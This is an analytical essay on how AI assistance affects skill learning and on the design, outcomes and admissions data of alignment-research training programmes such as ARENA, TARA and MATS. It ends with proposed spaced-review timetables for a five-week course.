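People used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the users into six groups.

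| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
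| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the programmers who had no assistant. The 12 in the bottom three rows averaged 33 percent. People chose their own way of working, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Testing whether trainees can use AI freely as long as they ask for explanations would require giving that advice to a randomly chosen group.

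Everyone took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show how much either group would have remembered a month later. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, and only answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need fewer instructions, to reduce learning further. That seems likely for people who hand over whole tasks, although an agent would also save them time for other things.

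### Newer studies of learning with AI

Later work has mostly had similar findings. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview, describes repeated findings that AI improves performance on the task at hand but leaves later unaided ability unchanged or lower. The results depend heavily on the assistant's design. The overview also cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

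*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, which would explain part of this. People also asked for more help when they had to give up less to get it, so even a small obstacle, such as keeping the assistant out of the code editor during exercises, might reduce how much trainees depend on it.

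*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except among those linked to the teams for two elite programming competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI to supplement their practice, while others use it as a replacement. But the study was observational, and the competitions may have selected people who would have improved anyway. A selective fellowship could similarly conclude that letting its trainees use AI does them no harm, even if the same policy would harm an ordinary class.

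The two experiments tested people only in the short term, so they don't show whether people who learn with AI, besides learning less, also forget faster. A programme would need to know this before deciding how much unaided practice to require.

### Experienced people who start using AI

A trainee who learns a skill without AI might still lose it by relying on AI at work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect these growths.

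The centres still carried out some colonoscopies without AI, so the team could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after AI was introduced. HMP Global Learning Network reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations before the change and 22.4 percent afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study ran only from September 2021 to March 2022, so the doctors' results fell within a few months.

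The study compares two periods, and things other than AI use may have changed between them. The analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex, but it couldn't adjust for every difference. Age was important because the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different study, describes that study's results as a reassuring sign that doctors who use AI detection can keep learning.

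Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to a machine pointing out the growths and looked less carefully without it. Budzyń and colleagues wrote of an effect on doctors' behaviour. A habit of inattention might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work, while a lost skill would need retraining. But when a researcher checks an AI agent's code for mistakes, inattention could be just as harmful as lost skill.

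### AI's share of research work in late 2026

How much this matters depends on how much research people will still do themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

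OpenAI's agents are less reliable without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimate that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The estimated success rate was 79 percent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

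AI already seems to be speeding up research considerably at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at its estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

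A better model can also save a researcher a lot of time. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model fine-tuning script with help from one of two Claude models, assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is nearly double the speed, a gain few courses could produce on a task like this.

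### Is AI taking over judgement too?

A common view is that coding fluency now matters less and research judgement matters more, because agents can write the code. The division of work at OpenAI and tests of AI models on open-ended tasks both support this view. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues included such tasks in METR's latest tests (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

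The other view is that AI is taking over judgement as well. On TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experimental taste, the best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time for experiments as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 with an expert. Efficiency on the test has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

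TasteVal gave the models a clear problem and quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two older models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though four tasks are too few to establish the drop firmly. The experts also had to design experiments without AI help, so the results don't show how much a good researcher can add to a good model.

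Neither the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified nor the experts' solutions contained a truly new component. The experts had a clearer advantage in judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

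People also disagree about what will happen next. Lifland and colleagues all expect 2027 to be the year when a company would first choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam calculates that estimates extrapolated from benchmarks overstate the length of the tasks AI can complete at an 80 percent success rate by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

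Naam's argument is a good reason to doubt the exact dates, but it doesn't make judgement a safe long-term specialism. On METR's evaluation-design tasks, the best models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about a year after someone starting a short programme in early 2027 would finish. AI seems most likely to take over experimental design on well-defined problems first, while people keep choosing the problems and checking the results for longer.

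### What a short course should teach

If judgement is what people will still need, a course should spend less time on fluent coding and more on choosing questions and designing experiments. Trainees usually get too little feedback in a few weeks to learn these skills well, but AI could help. If agents need only a day to run an experiment that a trainee used to spend a week coding, she could see the results of far more of her decisions during the course.

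Such an exercise could divide the work as TasteVal does. A trainee could propose experiments for an AI agent to run, write down the result she expects before each run, and explain any wrong predictions afterwards. This would give her retrieval practice and quick feedback on experimental design, though not on choosing problems. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who train this way become better researchers.

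If AI soon takes over judgement too, it matters less how long people retain their skills. A skill that lasts five years is no better than one that lasts two if nobody needs it after the second year. That would favour short programmes that prepare people for work they can start immediately, such as supervising agents and checking their results. It would also make a long apprenticeship riskier, because the work might have changed by the time the trainee finished.

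Checking results is worth teaching on either view. Trainees should learn to repeat runs, look for missing controls and find errors in code they didn't write. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with an AI assistant fell furthest behind those without one at finding errors, so trainees probably need to write and debug some code themselves, even if no employer will ask them to. They could do this without AI in the first exercises on each topic and use agents freely in their projects.

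A ban on AI during exercises may be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. These participants were paid online workers, and fellows who competed for their places have more reason to want to learn. Still, a programme that relies on unaided practice should explain to trainees why it matters and have them do some of it in person.

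## Fast training programmes for alignment researchers

People usually enter empirical alignment research through some combination of a taught course, a mentored fellowship and a first job. ARENA's taught course lasts 5 weeks, TARA's lasts 14, and the MATS fellowship lasts 10 to 12. All three programmes publish results, mostly surveys and job outcomes. None seems to have tested what its graduates can still do a year later.

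The steps don't always come in that order. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA in June 2026, eight had come from AI safety work or a fellowship. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that only 15 percent of those from MATS had done another fellowship first. Only seven people had gone directly between MATS and ARENA, although some may have left a short course off their profile.

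### What the work involves

Empirical alignment researchers run experiments to see how AI models behave and whether a given change improves their behaviour. In one project, fellows at Anthropic studied whether a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. They had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers, and the second model developed the same preference. Anthropic reports that this happened even when the data was carefully filtered, but only when both models came from the same base model.

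A researcher on a project like this might spend Monday writing code to generate and filter the numbers, leave a model training overnight, and spend Tuesday asking it thousands of times for its favourite animal. On Wednesday she might read some of the answers, notice that a bug had cut many of them short, and start again. She also needs a control, such as a second model trained on numbers from a teacher model without the preference for owls. By Friday she has a graph to show her mentor, who may ask whether the effect would appear with a different animal.

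Fellows do most of this work without their mentor present. According to MATS's applicant page, *Autumn 2026*, fellows work 40 hours a week and should expect to meet their mentor for at least one of those hours. Many mentors also answer questions online within a day, though one biosecurity mentor tells applicants that they will not debug code for fellows.

When MATS asked fellows from a 2024 group what had held them up, they mostly mentioned research methods and the details of machine learning code, not basic programming. They wanted help with storing experimental results, managing software packages in a team, and using reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) on language models. A taught course could cover all three in a few days.

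### ARENA

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a full-time course in London that covers a new topic each week. Participants hear a lecture in the morning and then work through coding exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on hand. In the last week they do a small research project, for which ARENA encourages them to replicate a published paper.

ARENA surveyed the 29 people on its January–February 2026 course and the 26 who finished its May–June course, each group before its first day and again on its last. The table gives their average ratings of their own skill, from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert).

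| Week | Topic | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (optional) | Neural network basics | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| 2 | Language models and interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| 4 | Evaluations | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| 5 | Research project | – | – |

In January, participants' ratings of their own interpretability skill nearly doubled. But they took the final survey on the last day, three weeks after the interpretability exercises and one week after the evaluations exercises. That left little time for them to forget what they had learned, and self-ratings are a poor measure of forgetting.

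The May ratings are weak evidence that some skill had already faded. They rose by 2.3 points for the first topic of the course, neural networks, and by 2.7, 3.0 and 3.6 for the later ones. But participants had rated themselves higher on neural networks to begin with, which left less room to improve, and the January gains did not increase steadily from topic to topic (2.5, 3.3, 3.0 and 3.4).

Self-ratings also depend on who gives them. The May group had the most academic experience of any so far, with 12 people who had a PhD or were working on one, yet it rated itself lower than the January group on most topics at the start. ARENA attributes this to researchers from other fields being especially aware of what they don't know. That is probably right, but it is also a reason to be careful with the final ratings, since someone who rates herself 7 for interpretability after one week may not yet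 know what a 10 would require.

Questions about specific skills are slightly more informative. In May, participants' average confidence that they could build an agent that learns by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, rose from 2.9 to 7.6. Asking them to build one would be an easy way to check this. ARENA gives applicants a coding test before admitting them, but it reported no test at the end of either course.

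Participants in January estimated that they would have needed 9.4 weeks to learn alone what ARENA taught them in four. This is the sum of their average guesses for the four topics, which were about three weeks each for interpretability and reinforcement learning and a week and a half each for the other two. The May group's guesses totalled 9.6 weeks. People can't really know how long they would have taken without the course, though the two groups' totals are close.

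Even if the estimate is right, it measures how fast people learned the material, not how long they will remember it. Someone who took nine weeks would have practised for longer and had more chances to return to earlier topics, so she might know more a year later. But she might also have given up before finishing. One participant in May said the main benefit of ARENA was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed.

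Six of the 26 people in May found the course too short. Mostly, they wanted more time to review what they had learned and catch up when they fell behind, more than they wanted extra topics. Some people said they had got only about halfway through the interpretability material.

The job figures from the last day are also hard to credit to the course. In May, six people had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through ARENA or the office it shares with other AI safety groups. In January, four people were in hiring processes, one of them thanks to ARENA. On the course before that, ARENA counted four people with offers to start or continue full-time work in the field.

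Most participants are still looking for work when they finish ARENA, so job outcomes would need to be measured six months or a year later. ARENA lists MATS, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute among the places its alumni have gone, but it doesn't seem to have published a follow-up survey with numbers.

### TARA

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, teaches part of the ARENA syllabus to people who can't leave their jobs or studies. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes the programme's first course, held in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays between March and May 2025. Each session ran from 9:30 to 5:00 and covered roughly one day of ARENA.

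| Topic | ARENA (weekdays) | TARA (Saturdays) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5 | 3 |
| Language models and interpretability | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 5 | 3 |
| Project | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 14 |

The organisers left out reinforcement learning because the full syllabus would have taken 25 weeks at this pace. Several participants asked for it anyway.

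Outside the project phase, participants also studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes during the week. Together with the Saturday sessions, including breaks, that makes about 120 hours over the 11 weeks of taught topics. If ARENA's days are as long as TARA's, its participants spend about 113 hours on the same three topics. The two courses therefore seem to spend about the same amount of time on the topics they share.

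Nineteen of the 21 people who started TARA finished it, which is impressive for a course held every Saturday for three months. TARA asked for a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and paid back 165 to those who finished. Graduates had to complete a project but attend only 10 of the 14 Saturdays, so they could have missed four sessions.

In an announcement for a later course, TARA (2026) reports that 9 of the 15 graduates it tracked from 2025 had found a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. If those 15 came from the 19 who finished the first course, the true share is between 47 and 68 percent, depending on how many of the other four found one. Anything in that range would be a good result for a course that cost about 900 Australian dollars a person, although volunteers did some of the work and other grants paid some of the organisers. But a fellowship is more training, so some of the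 nine had moved from one training programme to another.

ARENA and TARA use the same exercises on very different timetables, but too much else differs for a comparison of the two to test massed against spaced practice. ARENA had 571 applicants for its May course and started with 27 people, after a coding test and interviews. TARA picked 21 of 46 applicants from their written applications alone. ARENA participants worked next door to professional researchers and had several teaching assistants, while TARA employed one, who taught remotely. TARA participants also worked or studied during the week, so the software engineers among them kept programming between sessions.

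The two programmes also measured different outcomes. ARENA asked participants to rate their own skills on the last day, and TARA counted jobs and fellowships after a year. Neither tested participants' skills some time after the training ended.

TARA's timetable also spaces practice less than it seems to. A participant who trained a sparse autoencoder one Saturday in April had little reason to train another unless her project called for it. She did use the same basic tools on several Saturdays in a row, with a week between sessions instead of the single night at ARENA. A week is closer to the three to five weeks that suit a test a year later, but still well short.

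### MATS

Unlike taught courses, which give everyone the same exercises, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) gives each fellow a research project and a mentor, often from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The autumn 2026 programme ran for ten weeks in Berkeley and London, and others have run for twelve. Fellows meet their mentor for an hour each week, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who helps them plan the project and get past obstacles. Fellows write a research plan about halfway through and present their results at the end.

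At 40 hours a week, a fellow spends 400 to 480 hours on research, as few as ten to twelve of them with a mentor. Fellows rarely have enough time to finish a piece of research. In 2024, almost all the fellows who stayed on for a four-month extension told MATS that they had only just gained momentum in the first ten weeks and were still far from publishable results. About 75 percent of the 36 fellows on that extension went on to publish something, such as a paper, a blog post or code.

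Extensions now last 6 to 12 months. MATS tells applicants that it accepts roughly 80 percent of the fellows who ask for one, but it has also announced that over 80 percent of all fellows receive one. Both can be true only if nearly everyone applies. Either way, most people who do the ten-week programme spend most of a year or longer on supported research. If they are good researchers a year after starting, much of their skill may come from the extension.

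### What MATS alumni report

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which had ended in 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent. Of those who replied, 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently.

That makes 78 percent, or about 56 people. If none of the 85 or so alumni who didn't reply were doing such work, the share would be 36 percent. The true figure is probably much nearer the top of that range, because MATS gives a figure of about 80 percent for its alumni in a later announcement, and Clay got a similar one for all nine fellowships combined. Clay warns that this estimate was quick and used no formal definition of AI safety work. It also covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has left the field has less reason to do that.

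The results of the 2024 extension look weaker. MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 fellows about five months after the extension ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work, and three had no job or funding. Most fellows had hoped to join an existing safety organisation, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so. In an earlier survey of 16 of the fellows, worries about technical readiness were among the most common, and MATS acknowledged that the programme didn't seem to address them fully. Any percentages based on so few people are rough, and the job market has changed a great deal since 2024.

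Alumni disagree about whether teaching was the main way MATS helped them. When asked in 2024 how it had helped them get through hiring rounds, 49 percent mentioned research or technical skills and 38 percent mentioned career capital, or what an employer can see on a CV. MATS also asked alumni what had made the difference in a 2025 survey, which had 123 respondents.

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
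|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional contacts | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

More alumni in this survey named skills than any other single benefit. MATS, however, summarised the results as showing that contacts and credentials dominate and that alumni named skills less often. That makes sense only if CVs, contacts and references are counted as one group, with 75 mentions in total. But this compares three answers with one, and the same person may have given all three.

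Alumni seem to value both. But their answers are impressions of their own progress, and MATS warns that the alumni who took part were unusually engaged and successful. Those who got a job after MATS may also prefer to credit their own skills rather than a mentor's recommendation.

### Two other fellowships

The Anthropic Fellows programme lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65 percent have published work from their fellowship and over 35 percent have joined the company full-time. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that over 80 percent of the first group produced papers, but that group had only 10 to 15 people and stayed for six months. The lower overall figure could reflect the shorter programme, the larger intake, or recent fellows whose papers aren't out yet.

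The hiring figure is unusually reliable because Anthropic knows whom it employs. But the fellowship also works as a four-month job interview, so Anthropic can hire the fellows who turn out to be good, whether or not they improved while they were there.

LASR Labs in London puts participants in teams of three or four, and each team has 13 weeks to choose a question and submit a paper on it. Participants spend the first week comparing possible projects before they state a preference. This gives them some practice in choosing research questions, a part of research judgement that a course of set exercises leaves out. LASR Labs reports that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it doesn't say how many people that is or how it traced them.

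### Who gets in

About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme, which made about 120 offers, roughly one for every 18 applicants. In May, MATS (2026) analysed data from five admissions rounds to see how well the process works. Two parts of the analysis, *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, compare what MATS knew about applicants with the ratings mentors later gave them. CodeSignal is a commercial coding test.

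| MATS programme | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and mentor rating (correlation) | Variation in mentor ratings explained by application data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 26% |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher on the test than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A useless predictor would get 0.5. The test therefore predicted fairly well who got into MATS, but among those who got in, higher scorers did not get better mentor ratings. The three correlations average about −0.09 across 198 fellows, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06.

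Coding skill may still matter in research, because mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, and admission can hide a real connection. Suppose MATS admits one applicant who codes brilliantly but has done little research, and another who codes passably but has written two good papers. It rejects a third who codes passably and has done little research, so no mentor rates her. Among those admitted, the weaker coders then tend to be the stronger researchers, and a high score on the coding test looks irrelevant to research ability or even like a bad sign.

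A general coding test may also miss what fellows need, because the 2024 fellows mostly struggled with research methods and the details of machine learning code. MATS uses such results to plan its admissions, and the analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That seems reasonable for choosing among applicants who can already program, but it doesn't follow that a training course can skip programming.

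The last column of the table probably overstates how well MATS can predict ratings. Each figure comes from only 55 to 67 people. For the 9.0 programme, MATS used at least seven pieces of information to predict the ratings of 55 fellows, and seven random numbers would explain about 13 percent of the variation by chance. (MATS's text puts the share at under 25 percent in every programme, which doesn't match its own figures of 34 and 26.)

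Mentor ratings are also a blunt measure. Mentors scored four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but their overall impression of the fellow accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the scores, so a mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to rate her highly on everything. The ratings also measure how good a fellow was during the programme, not how much she improved, so they can't show what MATS taught her.

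Still, most of the differences between fellows' ratings had little to do with anything in their applications, which suggests that MATS can't easily pick out its best fellows in advance. Some of those differences are probably due to luck with the project or the mentor, and some to how strictly each mentor rates. Selection could still matter, because the people MATS turned away might have done much worse. A fellowship that admits only the top 5 percent of its applicants could owe most of its record to that selection, even if it can't rank the people it admits.

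### The case for the programmes

People who run these programmes can argue that, even if ten weeks of training doesn't last by itself, a short programme finds talented people, introduces them to the field, and prepares them for a job or longer fellowship where they keep learning. Bahrick and Hall's results on school algebra support the last part of this argument.

The numbers fit this account fairly well. Most MATS fellows continue into an extension, and most of the alumni who can be traced still work in AI safety. They have had little chance to forget what they learned, because they use it every week.

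Contacts seem to be a large part of the benefit too. In the 2024 survey, 63 percent of MATS alumni said they had met a research collaborator through the programme. 82 percent said that the other fellows were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant one, and 72 percent said the same of their mentor. Contacts can also help people learn. A fellow who shares an office with professional researchers may benefit from them as PhD students seemed to benefit from active postdocs.

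A five-week taught course can also help people decide whether they want the career, in much less time than the first year of a PhD. Of 33 people on one earlier ARENA course, four went straight into AI safety roles, 24 were looking for one, and two decided against working in the field. ARENA has argued that its course is among the most cost-effective in technical AI safety, because it admits able people and pays for their travel and accommodation but not a salary.

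Average survey scores may also miss most of a programme's value. MATS staff wrote after the summer 2023 programme that the top one to five fellows might account for most of its impact. If so, a funder should care more about whether MATS finds and keeps those few people than about how much the typical fellow remembers.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that participants might have become alignment researchers anyway. When MATS asked its 2023 fellows what they would have done that summer without the programme, 50 percent said they might have done research independently and 46 percent said they might have built up their skills alone (they could choose more than one answer). Some would surely have moved into other work, but they were motivated and had other ways into the field. The null result for PhD boot camps also shows that a short course can add little for people who go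 on to learn by doing research.

To find out, MATS would need to know what happened to similar people who didn't take part. It put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in 2026, and those who never got a place would make a useful but imperfect comparison group, since the mentors had ranked them lower. Most of the Dare IT mentees who found technology jobs would probably have done so anyway. If the same is true of MATS fellows, the programme's effect could be modest even with a placement rate of 80 percent.

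Clay's data raise a related concern, that people may do one programme after another instead of starting work. Eleven percent of alumni across the nine fellowships had gone on to another fellowship, though only 7 percent of those from MATS had. A second fellowship can still be useful, because some people may need six months of support to change careers, and a second project provides spaced practice that a single short programme can't. The greater concern is how success is measured, because a programme that counts a further fellowship as success can look effective even if its graduates never get a job.

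A fellowship also takes time that people could spend building other skills. One MATS alumnus thought that staying in a job as a machine learning engineer would probably have improved their engineering more, because the technical problems there were harder. Another would have spent more time learning to code. A fellowship may improve such people's research judgement while their other skills improve more slowly than they would have elsewhere. None of the surveys could detect this, because their questions covered what people gained and seldom what they missed.

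The career argument fails for graduates who don't find work. The three fellows from the 2024 extension who had no work five months later weren't getting regular practice from a job, and neither is an ARENA graduate who spends a year applying for jobs. For them it matters a great deal whether the training itself lasts. They are also the least likely to answer an alumni survey, so the programmes know least about the graduates who could best show how much of a short course lasts without a job to maintain it.

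## Timetables, refreshers and delayed tests for a short programme

A programme can't guarantee its graduates a job that keeps them in practice, but it can change when they practise. A five-week course, for example, might run for 200 hours, with two four-hour sessions a day. Like ARENA, it would spend one week each on neural network basics, interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and end with a week-long project.

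This block timetable concentrates practice on each topic in a single week. The longest possible gap between sessions on a topic is therefore four days, whereas a gap of three to five weeks would suit a test a year later. The course is long enough for a trainee to return to neural networks after four weeks, interpretability after three and reinforcement learning after two, but the timetable doesn't include any of these returns.

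### The same hours in a different order

The return timetable below uses the same 200 hours and still gives each topic ten sessions, eight when the topic is new and two later. In the two later sessions, marked "review", trainees solve fresh problems on the topic from memory.

| Week | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural networks | Neural networks | Neural networks | Neural networks | Interpretability |
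| 2 | Interpretability | Interpretability | Interpretability | Neural networks review; reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning; interpretability review | Evaluations | Evaluations |
| 4 | Evaluations | Evaluations | Reinforcement learning review; project | Project | Project |
| 5 | Interpretability review; project | Evaluations review; project | Reinforcement learning review; project | Neural networks review; project | Evaluations review; project |

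The next table gives the resulting gaps in days. The last column adds a refresher session four weeks after the course ends.

| Topic | Before first review | Before second review | Before the refresher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 7 | 21 | 29 |
| Interpretability | 7 | 12 | 32 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Evaluations | 7 | 3 | 28 |

Neural networks is the only topic that gets a three-week gap during the course, and no timetable could give the last topic a long gap. *Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review* (Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues, 2014) reports the same limit in a Spanish course that introduced about one chapter a week. Spaced review helped most with the early chapters and made no difference for the final ones. The review took about 30 minutes a week, or a tenth of the time students spent on the course, so even a few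 short sessions can help.

A one-week gap is also better than it looks. Cepeda and colleagues fitted a formula to their trivia results that predicts recall for any gap before a single review. For a test 350 days later, it gives 15 percent with a gap of one week, 19 percent with three weeks and 17 percent with eight. (The formula seems unreliable for very short gaps. It implies that people with the best gap recall five times as much as people with a three-minute gap, when the real figure was 1.8 times.)

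Given these numbers, a simpler plan may be to keep the block timetable and add only the refresher. Trainees would then return to each topic after five to eight weeks, which is later than ideal but does little harm. A programme that can make only one change should probably add the refresher. However, it adds hours, and graduates have dispersed by then. After eight weeks, some may also have forgotten a procedure so completely that they need to relearn it from scratch.

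### What trainees should do in a review

*Successive relearning* is a better model for a review session than rereading old notes, which would waste most of the session. People practise something until they get it right, then do so again in later sessions. According to the review *Successive Relearning*, the method is common outside education, but few students use it.

*The Power of Successive Relearning* (Rawson, Dunlosky and Sciartelli, 2013) reports a test of the method in an introductory psychology course. Students practised recalling definitions from the course in four sessions over about ten days. On the exam, they answered 84 percent of the questions on those concepts correctly, compared with 72 percent on concepts they had studied only in their usual way. When they were asked to recall the definitions 24 days after the exam, they scored 64 percent on the concepts they had practised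 and 17 percent on the others.

Part of that large difference comes from extra study time, because the students did no additional work on the other concepts. A fairer comparison is with concepts that students reread in the same number of sessions, on which they scored 46 percent. The sessions also got shorter, from an average of 35 minutes across all the study methods for the first to eight and seven minutes for the last two, when students had only one set of definitions left to practise.

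Mathematical procedures benefited much less. In *All Good Things Must Come to an End* (Rawson, Dunlosky and Janes, 2020), students learned four types of probability problem. One group practised in a single session until they had solved three problems of each type. The other group solved one problem of each type in each of three weekly sessions. On new problems a week after their last practice, the weekly group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.49).

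One reason is that a single correct solution didn't mean a student had learned the method. After solving one problem, students got the next one of the same type right only about half the time. The equivalent figure for people learning foreign words in an earlier experiment was 89 percent. The test also came after just a week, and Rohrer and Taylor's students had shown no reliable benefit from spacing at that delay either. For coding and statistics, it therefore seems sensible to teach a technique until trainees can use it several times in a row, and only then start spacing out the practice.

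Trainees also need different problems each time. *The Benefits of Successive Relearning on Multiple Learning Outcomes* (Higham, Zengel and colleagues, 2021) compared recall with rereading over ten weeks, with similar time spent on each sentence. At the end of the semester, students correctly filled in 55 percent of the blanks they had practised by recall and 41 percent of those whose answers they had reread. But when the blank was in a different part of the same sentence, the scores were 53 and 50 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

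If practising a fill-in-the-blank question loses most of its benefit when the blank moves to a different word, repeating last month's notebook probably won't teach anyone to handle a new research problem. In an interpretability review session, a trainee could get a model she hasn't seen and a question about its behaviour, with no hint that activation patching is the right method. She would start from an empty file, without notes or AI, and look things up only after a serious attempt.

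### The costs of returning to old topics

The return timetable has 17 changes of topic, compared with four on the block timetable. If each change takes half an hour, trainees lose an extra six and a half hours, or about 3 percent of the course. They also have a fifth less time with each topic when it is new, which could hurt those who are already struggling to keep up.

The return timetable disrupts the project more than any other part of the course. Trainees have five whole days for the project on the block timetable, but two and a half days, a weekend and then five afternoons on the return timetable. The longer spread gives a model time to train overnight, but it breaks up the sustained work that makes an intensive course attractive. If the project is the priority, a programme could drop the reviews in week 5 and rely on the refresher.

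Trainees may also like the course less. ARENA's participants in January 2026 rated their enjoyment 9.7 out of 10, and a score that high gives a programme good reason to keep its timetable. Samani and Pan (2021), in *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics*, alternated topics in students' homework for eight weeks. On two surprise tests with harder, unfamiliar problems, the median improvements were 50 and 125 percent. Yet students tended to rate the mixed homework as more difficult and wrongly believed that they learned less from it.

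In a survey described in *Students’ Perceptions of Effective Math Learning Strategies*, 65 percent of students preferred practising one type of problem at a time and 18 percent preferred a mixture. Students who found mixed assignments hard and slow tended to dislike them and, to a lesser extent, to doubt that they worked. Explaining the research to trainees may therefore persuade them that reviews are useful without making them like reviews any more.

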